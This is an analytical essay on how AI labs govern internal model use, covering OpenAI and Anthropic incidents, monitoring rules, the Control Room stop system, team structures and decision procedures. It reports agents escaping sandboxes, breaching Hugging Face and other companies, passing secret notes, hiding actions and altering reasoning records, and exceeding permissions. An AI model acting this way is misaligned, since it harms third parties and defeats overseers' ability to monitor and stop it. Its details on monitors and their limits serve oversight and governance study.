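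### Why a review before public release is too late

A review just before public release is too late to prevent anything the model has already done inside the company. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the danger of internal use to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who were not passengers.

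Transformer reports that staff who evaluate models often use versions without the public safeguards. It describes how a malicious employee or an intruder could use such a version for a cyberattack, and how the model might copy itself to a server that the company does not control.

Models that help build their successors pose a less dramatic danger. Anthropic says its model Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's code, and OpenAI reported that the share of computing power it devotes to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. A model that slightly altered an experiment or hid an inconvenient result could mislead the researchers who decide what is safe. Such interference would be hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a research question in advance.

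In an internal exercise, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only on Slack. The exercise used a public programming contest whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead, according to OpenAI. The company quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

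The harm was small, but OpenAI could not take the information back. The company paused access, built new tests, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each action in it looks acceptable.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases with the new protections. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low-severity rating seems to depend partly on luck, and a reviewer should consider what an action would have done if it had worked.

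Transformer reports that the public learned of the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened, when the model was still unreleased. An internal model can therefore be well ahead of anything outsiders can test. If abilities doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of about 1.5 in ten weeks. This is only an illustration, because one model's delay does not measure the usual gap between internal and public models.

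Holding back a release can widen the gap. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That decision protects customers but doesn't settle whether employees should keep using the model, so internal use needs its own review and decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an internal OpenAI evaluation of dangerous cybersecurity abilities caused real damage. The agents being tested left the test environment and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of the company's incident report. METR's separate investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the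 test was scored.

There were signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. On 4 July, an internal service they used to exchange messages became unstable and stopped, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune and OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

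According to those dates, OpenAI's staff had a security incident open six days before the attack, and they took another week after the attack ended to connect it with their own agents. On 5 July they may have seen only a broken service, and so had no obvious reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI had the authority to stop its own test, so the failure was mainly a lack of information. The monitoring had not flagged what the agents were doing, and the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were the source.

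Gioino reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test. This is sensible because refusals would hide the model's ability. But the more a tester does to draw out a dangerous ability, the more the test depends on its containment, so the test plan needs its own safety review before anyone runs it. The reviewers should know which protections are off, what the model could reach if it got out, and who can stop it at any hour.

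Anthropic had similar problems. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies during tests, while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty evaluations went back to April, so some of the intrusions may have gone unnoticed for about three months. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

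Two laboratories with separate staff and systems made much the same mistake, which suggests the usual way of testing was at fault rather than one careless team. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations may not represent how companies use their models internally. He called missing safeguards "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents but did not link them to a specific incident. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general goes further, alleging in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control at OpenAI.

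Even afterwards, it was hard to establish what had happened. Sam Manning, also of GovAI, said the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and change the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on those records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI has since recommended storing agents' records so that nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

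### The August pause and the 30-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from doing any work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools able to reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. In this training, a model attempts tasks and learns from scores, so it often has tools and takes many actions by itself. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

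Early evidence about Astra's cybersecurity skills was another reason for the pause. OpenAI explained in its 18 August post that it chose to move safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. This order seems sensible, since stopping safety research as well would delay the work needed to end the pause.

OpenAI introduced new monitoring rules during the same period. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Alerts about likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

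This rule shifts the burden of proof, because work stops unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. Without it, a responder might feel obliged to show that something was wrong before interrupting an expensive training run. Help Net Security's list of teams does not include policy staff. They are hardly needed to stop a job, but if an agent has reached another organisation's systems, they need to know almost as soon as the responders do.

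The rule first covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After its determination of 7 August, OpenAI extended the rule to every use of Astra with tools.

The first layers of monitoring are probes that check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns and a second model that reviews its reasoning and use of tools. According to Business Today, an investigating agent can then read the full record and decide whether people need to intervene. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point at which the agents had left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face.

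Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop a test. The result is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and audits of current activity among its other checks. METR will also examine the monitoring as one of several embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company.

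### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent doing a training task got through a fault in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports.

OpenAI detected the problem much faster than in July, and learned of it from its own monitor rather than from a victim. But the containment had failed again, and stopping the work took much longer than noticing the problem. If the August rule applied to this run, the staff should have paused it within half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as watching what the agent would do. But a rule that depends on people deciding quickly can fail even when the right people have the information.

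OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

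The responder on duty can reasonably halt a single run, but somebody senior has to decide whether to pause every leading model and when it is safe to restart. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines also suggest tracking whether models recognise tests, and setting levels at which this would block a run. The Indian Express notes that they cover only this kind of training, and not internal or external deployment.

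### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it operates:

1. A researcher starts a job, and Control Room gives it an identification number. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.

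3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends the number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.

4. The engine refuses any further requests from that job. The model produces nothing more for it within 35 seconds of the instruction.

The delay exists because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails, the inference engine refuses all requests. Researchers write many different programs and change them often, so OpenAI put the stop in the engine rather than relying on each researcher to include one.

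The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated monitor triggers the stop. In September, deciding to stop the job may have taken most of the two and a half hours, and a faster switch would not have shortened that. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by making the stop automatic when a monitor detects that a model in research has reached the internet. A person still has to decide in less obvious cases.

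Control Room also works only on models that request its permission. The Insider reports that OpenAI continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system. But Control Room could not stop a copy of a model on somebody else's server, and refusing further output does not undo what an agent has already done. These limits are a good reason to treat the system as a supplement to earlier testing and review.

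### Costs and delays

Monitoring under the new controls adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power used for the model activity it covers, and Help Net Security reports that the security work caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. An OpenAI employee known as Roon said that the company had withdrawn the long-running model, a "well loved system", from staff "at expense to internal acceleration". Reviewers may rely for information on some of the people who lose a useful tool in a pause, which makes it harder to leave the decision to an informal agreement among colleagues.

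Anthropic has also delayed pretraining (the first and largest phase of training) of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company says it decided this independently of any safety incidents. If so, a company can slow down without an emergency, and a planned delay can give reviewers time before a worrying result puts them under pressure.

According to A News, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and cites this as a reason for common standards that would keep cautious companies from losing ground to their rivals. It has an interest in stressing the disadvantage, because it wants rules that would bind its competitors too. But the August and September pauses together did stop parts of its most advanced training for about 25 days.

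## Where the testers sit in the company

A tester's manager usually decides which models the tester works on, how long the work may take and who reads the results first. If that manager is trying to launch the model, a worrying result gets in the way of the manager's own project. A tester whose manager has nothing to do with the model may not hear about it until it is almost finished.

### Three arrangements

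A company can set up a separate risk team to test models that other people build. It can put testers inside the teams that develop the models. Or it can divide its specialists by subject, such as biology and cybersecurity, and have them all report to one head of safety. In practice, companies mix these arrangements.

| | Separate risk team | Testers inside development teams | Subject specialists under one head |
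|---|---|---|---|
| Access to early checkpoints | Only when developers hand them over | As soon as the developers have them | Depends on each group's contact with developers |
| Freedom to report bad news | Greater, because the testers' manager does not own the launch | Smaller, because the testers' manager wants to launch | Depends on who manages the head |
| Who sees all the risks together | The team and its head | Nobody, unless someone has that job as well | The head |

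Someone needs to see all the risks together because several small worries can add up to a large one. Suppose specialists in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement each think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has crossed the threshold in their area. Each might reasonably let work continue. If the three chances are independent, the probability that the model has crossed at least one threshold is

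1 − 0.9^3 = 0.27

A person who sees all three estimates has a much better reason to delay the next stage than any one specialist has. The chances are probably not independent, since a model that reasons better in general is likely to improve in all three areas at once. At the extreme, the model crosses either all the thresholds or none, and the chance of crossing at least one stays at 10 per cent. But no specialist can tell from one subject alone which case applies.

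### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the national security risks of the company's models, is closest to a separate risk team. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes three tasks that it shared with the Alignment Science team:

1. Work out which capabilities would call for stronger protections than the company then had. Anthropic called the stronger set AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It covered theft of the model by groups without state backing, and misuse through the company's products.

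2. Work with the staff building those protections, so that they guarded against the right risks.

3. Identify capabilities that even ASL-3 could not handle, and keep testing for them.

The second task connects testing with safeguards. The Security, Alignment Science and Trust and Safety teams were developing the ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic found that these improved when the people planning attacks on them worked closely with the researchers studying the threats. Alignment Science was both studying the threats and building the protections. This avoids a handover between teams, but a team may then be judging its own work.

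Anthropic had an Alignment Stress Testing team whose job was to challenge other teams, as what the company called a "second line of defense". The team considered whether testers had failed to draw out some of Claude 3 Opus's capabilities. Anthropic summarised the team's comments for the US Department of Commerce and shared the comments themselves with its board of directors, so a board member who read them would have known about the doubts over the test as well as its result.

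The testers also had some ties to the developers, as the Finetuning team, which adapts models after their first phase of training, helped build the evaluations. Anthropic's rules required it to test a model, even during training, once the model had used four times the computing power of the last one tested, and to retest its most capable model every three months. Early access therefore depended less on a developer remembering to call the testers. These were the rules in May 2024, and Anthropic has since revised its policy.

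Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) covers the following year, in which the company released four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges in a public cybersecurity benchmark within five attempts, up from about 5 per cent for the company's best model a year earlier. In a small biology study, the model gave novices some help with planning, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the ASL-3 threshold but that its models were getting closer, and invested more in getting the protections ready in time. The staff building safeguards heard about the rising score before the model crossed the threshold, as they should.

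Neither post names the executive the Frontier Red Team reports to. Anthropic published both under "Policy" on its website, and the team's work included testing with government agencies, so it probably had regular contact with policy staff, but this is weak evidence about who managed it. Reporting to the policy department would keep the team away from managers with launch dates to meet, but would also put it further from the training runs.

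Anthropic also argues that the team's work helps the company move "faster, not slower", because it plans evaluations and protections in advance. This is plausible, though a red team that has to justify itself by speed could find it awkward to recommend a long delay.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed in 2023, was nominally separate but not isolated. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Johannes Heidecke, who became head of safety systems in 2024, worked on preparedness evaluations, alignment, and the rules used to reward models in training.

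Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, left the post and became an intern on a healthcare team at the company. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (Obsolete, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as the new head of Preparedness (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

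A larger change followed in July, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The Next Web counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Wired published the news on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began, so the change was not a response to it.

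Then, in August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). OpenAI gave the same statement to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

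The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior specialists are responsible for separate subjects. OpenAI lists these as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and says all three leads report to Jain. They disagree about whether these people still make up a Preparedness team. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's denial.

Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. If OpenAI's account is right, Jain at least should have it. How much this difference matters in practice depends on whether the three leads still compare results and write one assessment, which the statement does not cover. The statement also leaves out Scandinaro, so his role is unclear.

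OpenAI's three leads cover the three areas that its 2025 framework tracks most closely. The statement names no lead for the framework's research categories, such as working autonomously for long periods, though someone may well be responsible for them.

The July merger probably matters more than the dispute over the team's name. If both reporting lines still hold, a biology result goes from the subject lead to Jain and then to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. The route is the same whether or not the leads call themselves the Preparedness team.

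OpenAI presents the closer link as an improvement. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". CTech does not give a source for the quotation, but it may be a blog post about personnel changes that Brockman published that month. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes other passages from that post. CTech also gets one departing executive's job title wrong, so its wording of the quotation may not be exact.

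Another statement by Brockman is easier to trace. In an August post on his personal blog, he admitted that OpenAI's models had proved more capable of real cyberattacks at Hugging Face than the company had thought. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* notes that this admission came after the reported break-up of the team, but that the order doesn't prove a connection.

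If anything, the dates are evidence against the older arrangement. The attack ended on 13 July, when by all accounts the Preparedness team still existed, so the underestimate happened while that team was in place. On 7 August, about a week after the reported break-up, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. At least one serious finding therefore reached senior people under the new arrangement, although much of the testing behind it may have been done under the old one.

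### Separation of duties and integration

The Frontier Model Forum reports that most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from their development teams. It says some developers may also separate the people who run the assessments from the people who make the final decision, so that technical experts can judge the danger without direct pressure from the project. Some may also use methodology reviewers, who took no part in the assessment, to check whether different methods would have led to a different conclusion.

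Several accounts from OpenAI suggest that the pressure is real. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. OpenAI told the Times that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

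David Robinson, a former employee who worked on drafting the Preparedness Framework during his three and a half years there, makes a similar complaint about the company as a whole. He argues that it "sprints from one launch to the next" and that laboratories should work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against human error. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports OpenAI's response that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In the lawsuit that ITPro covers, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Unnamed employees, a former employee and a plaintiff are not neutral witnesses, but they describe much the same problem.

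A supporter of integration could answer that separation would not have solved the problem. The two employees did get their warning to top executives, but the executives were the ones with the deadline in mind. An independent team would have faced the same executives, and it might also have arrived later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* notes that a safety team brought in at the end of development finds many of the important decisions already made.

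Another reason for integration in Chen's memo is that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen told Wired, in a statement quoted by PYMNTS, that he wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. If that happens, a biology specialist could object to a training plan before the company spends money on it.

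Testers can get involved early without working for the developers. Anthropic's 2024 rules required testing at a certain amount of computing power, regardless of who managed the testers. Researchers and testers can also review planned training runs together or track early indicators without sharing a manager. The Frontier Model Forum describes both practices.

Putting both jobs under one executive also makes disagreements less visible. If the head of research and the head of safety disagree as equals, they have to take the question to somebody above them. Glaese is responsible for both, so she can settle it herself. She may well decide in favour of caution, but nobody above her needs to learn that there was a disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group could still review her decision, although OpenAI's wording does not require a review at every stage.

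Another weakness of separate teams is that a company can close them fairly easily. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in 2026, according to Tom's Guide, and CTech reports that it also dissolved a team for AGI readiness. A tester whom developers rely on every day is probably harder to remove than a team they meet only before a launch.

It seems better for testers to work with developers every day but report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few cases at two companies that differ in many other ways. A second line of defence is no guarantee either. Anthropic had described such a function two years before it disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during tests.

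### What testers need wherever they sit

Early access works best as a rule for every large training run. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show early indicators while a model trains, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If testers can open the same dashboard as the developers, nobody has to remember to tell them about a jump in capability. Testers also need enough computing power of their own to investigate the jump, or they will have to ask for it from the project they are checking.

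Testers' time needs protection because testing comes near the end of a project, which is often already late by then. Suppose a company plans to launch a model three weeks after training finishes, and the testers need two weeks. If training runs ten days late and the launch date stays the same, the testers have only 11 days. The company can avoid this by scheduling the launch for a set number of days after the testers receive the model, including a few extra days for surprises.

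Testers can protect their conclusions by writing down, before a test, which results would count as worrying. Anthropic did this in 2024, partly to resist later pressure to relax its standards, but admitted that such limits can be crude. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that testers often discover the flaws in a new test only while running it, so a rigid plan can stop them from following up something odd. This is especially relevant when they are looking for unexpected capabilities. A sensible compromise is to let testers change the plan as long as they record the change and the reason.

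The product manager will not welcome some results, so testers need someone else to report them to. By 2024 Anthropic let employees anonymously report concerns about how it was carrying out its safety policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer. It also shared evaluation reports with all employees, so people outside the project could notice something the reviewers had missed. The experience of the two OpenAI employees suggests that the person who receives a warning should have no stake in the launch date and should have to answer in writing. Staff also have to believe that reporting is safe. That may be harder at OpenAI since it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information, which Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes.

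The hardest findings to assign are those that don't belong to any one subject. Before the July attack, OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months. A biology specialist would have had no reason to look into this. A cybersecurity specialist might have ignored it until the agents broke into something, and a specialist in self-improvement might have seen the notes as only a strange way of sharing work. Each could reasonably have assumed that someone else was responsible for looking into them.

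One person should therefore be responsible for every finding that no team clearly covers, and either pass it to a specialist who accepts it or investigate it. Anthropic was building a Responsible Scaling Team in 2024 because its safety work crossed so many departments, and such a team could do this job. At OpenAI, Jain is the natural choice, but she also runs the rest of the safety organisation, so it would be better to make this somebody's main job. That person would need a couple of testers and some computing time to repeat odd results, which would otherwise probably remain anecdotes.

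## How a finding becomes a decision

The specialist who takes on a worrying finding usually cannot delay a model because of it. More senior people make that decision, and accounts published by Anthropic and OpenAI say that at both companies these are the top executives. The companies differ in who advises the executives, what the board has to approve, and which findings must go through the process.

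### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic sets out its main decisions about severe risks in Risk Reports, its published assessments of the overall risk from its models. A new one comes out every three to six months rather than with each model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four steps for approving one:

1. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report.

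2. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.

3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models.

4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

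The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. A stricter procedure makes sense here because every developer could use this argument to call its own contribution small while the total risk kept growing.

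The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual development and deployment decisions, so he can act between reports. He checks major contracts against the policy and decides what unclear wording in the policy means. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A co-founder can probably stand up to the chief executive more easily than an ordinary manager could, but he presumably also has a large stake in the company's success. Since he and the chief executive approve reports together, either can presumably block a report, though the policy has no rule for disagreements between them.

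Such an officer is unusual. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at just 34 per cent. The scores measure what companies have written down, not what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 policy.

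Employees have some ways to learn about risks and raise concerns without going through the two executives. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to an executive who does not work under McCandlish, and they can take a complaint about McCandlish himself to a board member.

### OpenAI's procedure

At OpenAI, testers report on a model's capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. The group also approves the company's threat models, according to the excerpts METR collected. A threat model describes how a capability could lead to severe harm, and OpenAI uses it to set the thresholds. The group therefore helps decide which results count as worrying before anyone runs a test.

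The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the leadership. OpenAI says the committee may oversee decisions, which could mean anything from reading summaries of those decisions to vetoing them, as the board could under the 2023 framework.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version by the end of November. It has already tightened several practices, so its staff may now be following stricter rules than the published ones.

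OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says the two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, and that only the newer one depends on legal limits for computing power. Staff may therefore have to assess the same finding twice, under different definitions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, after comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group |
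| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
| Who else can block | Board and Trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Possibly the board, through its committee |
| Formal place for policy staff | None named | None named, though some may sit on the advisory group |

Policy staff probably contribute more than the table suggests. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk, its report must cover what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and policy staff are the obvious people to write that part. But neither company's published procedure seems to require a policy officer's agreement before a decision.

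Amazon holds a go/no-go review before release. When tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team, which wants to launch the model, also applies the safeguards. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum ability the model would need to cause harm in that way. This works well for known dangers, but a danger nobody foresaw will have no threshold.

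### Findings outside the listed risks

OpenAI has five conditions for tracking a capability closely. A serious finding can easily fail some of them, as the notes that OpenAI's agents passed to one another before the Hugging Face attack illustrate. Suppose a tester had noticed the notes in May 2026 and tried to apply the conditions:

- **Plausible.** The notes could plausibly lead to severe harm, since agents that coordinate in secret may be able to avoid monitoring.

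- **Measurable.** The tester would probably have had no established test for secret coordination.

- **Severe.** This depends on what the agents are coordinating. Notes about how to divide up some programming work would be harmless.

- **Net new.** The risk has to go beyond what people could already cause without the model. Large groups of agents making their own plans would probably qualify.

- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm has to happen at once or be impossible to undo. Passing a note is neither, although an attack that the agents planned in their notes could be both.

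The finding would probably have fallen under one of OpenAI's research categories. The list OpenAI published in April 2025 covers long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, sandbagging, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological risks. Staff develop threat models and tests for these. But the High and Critical levels, which require the company to add safeguards, apply to the tracked categories. OpenAI can still pause a model over a finding in a research category, as it did with its long-running model, but someone has to decide to do it.

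Companies also differ in which risks they list. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, and it now handles persuasion through rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework. An unexpectedly persuasive model might therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind, while at OpenAI it would fall to the people who write and enforce the usage rules, some of whom are policy staff.

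These gaps are common. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

### One finding at two companies

Suppose testers give a half-trained model access to a copy of a well-defended company network. In 2 of 50 attempts it takes control of the network without human help, using a software flaw that nobody knew about. The developers had not expected this for another year.

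At OpenAI, the finding falls under cybersecurity, a tracked category. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The testers put the result in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group might ask whether the test network was as secure as a real one and recommend more tests. If leadership decides the model is Critical, the company must protect it during the rest of its training.

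At Anthropic, it is less clear where the finding should go. The current Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds, which cover helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping experts to make new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. The testers could still take the result to McCandlish, who can interpret the policy and approve or refuse development decisions. Anthropic also has a team that studies cyber risks, and a usage policy for dangers the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't cover. It may well act as fast as OpenAI, but none of its thresholds would require it to.

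The public might also hear about it late. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This rule covers only risks from misalignment or automated research. Other findings could wait for the next Risk Report. Reports can be six months apart, and each needs to cover only the period up to 30 days before publication, so a finding made just after that cutoff might go unpublished for about seven months. If Anthropic neither released the model nor used it internally, the finding might not have to appear at all.

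The result would be different if the model had helped novices make a known biological weapon, since both companies have thresholds for that. Neither procedure has a step for considering whether to tell the owners of similar networks about the software flaw, although they might need to know most urgently.

### Who has to prove what

Two successes in 50 attempts could justify either stopping or continuing, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose one company holds a model back until tests rule out a success rate above 1 per cent, while another proceeds unless tests show a rate of at least 10 per cent, both with 95 per cent confidence. Given this result, the first company would hold the model back and the second would proceed.

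If the model fails all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The first company holds the model back because it has not ruled out a rate above 1 per cent. The second goes ahead because the tests have not shown a rate of 10 per cent.

No result from 50 attempts could satisfy the first company, which would need about 300 failures in a row. The second company would need at least ten successes before it acted. Nine would not be convincing enough, because a model with a true rate of exactly 10 per cent has nearly a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least nine times, compared with about a 2.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least ten times. With nine or fewer successes, the two companies would reach opposite decisions.

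Both rules lead to mistakes. A model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would still succeed nine times or fewer in about 79 per cent of such tests, so the second company would usually let it go ahead. The first company would delay some models for no good reason. Given 300 attempts, a model with a true rate of only 0.1 per cent would have about a 26 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which would be enough to hold it back.

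Which mistake is worse depends on what each one costs. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and D the cost of a delay that would prevent this harm. Delay is the better choice on average when

qH > D, or q > D/H

If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the delay, a 1 per cent probability of danger is enough to justify waiting. When the possible harm is extreme, this is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

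In practice nobody has reliable figures for q or H. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard risk management also requires organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse it. AI companies have mostly not done this. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of them, and all scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition.

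### Acting before the proof

A company can handle this uncertainty with a precautionary classification, treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra before it had formally classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI took the same approach to biology in 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that by December of that year, OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High risk.

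A precautionary classification allows protections to start while people are still arguing about the evidence. However, it can make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model is very likely dangerous or has not been tested enough. The company may also rely on the precautionary classification for years if the tests do not improve.

Anthropic's biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). This made it hard to use the thresholds in the company's safety policy as clear red lines that could win public agreement, and it was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

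### What a safety case adds to a score

OpenAI now requires a safety case for any research job that involves agents. Stelling and colleagues describe three main arguments that developers use in a safety case: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the developer's protections would prevent harm even if the model has the ability, and that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm.

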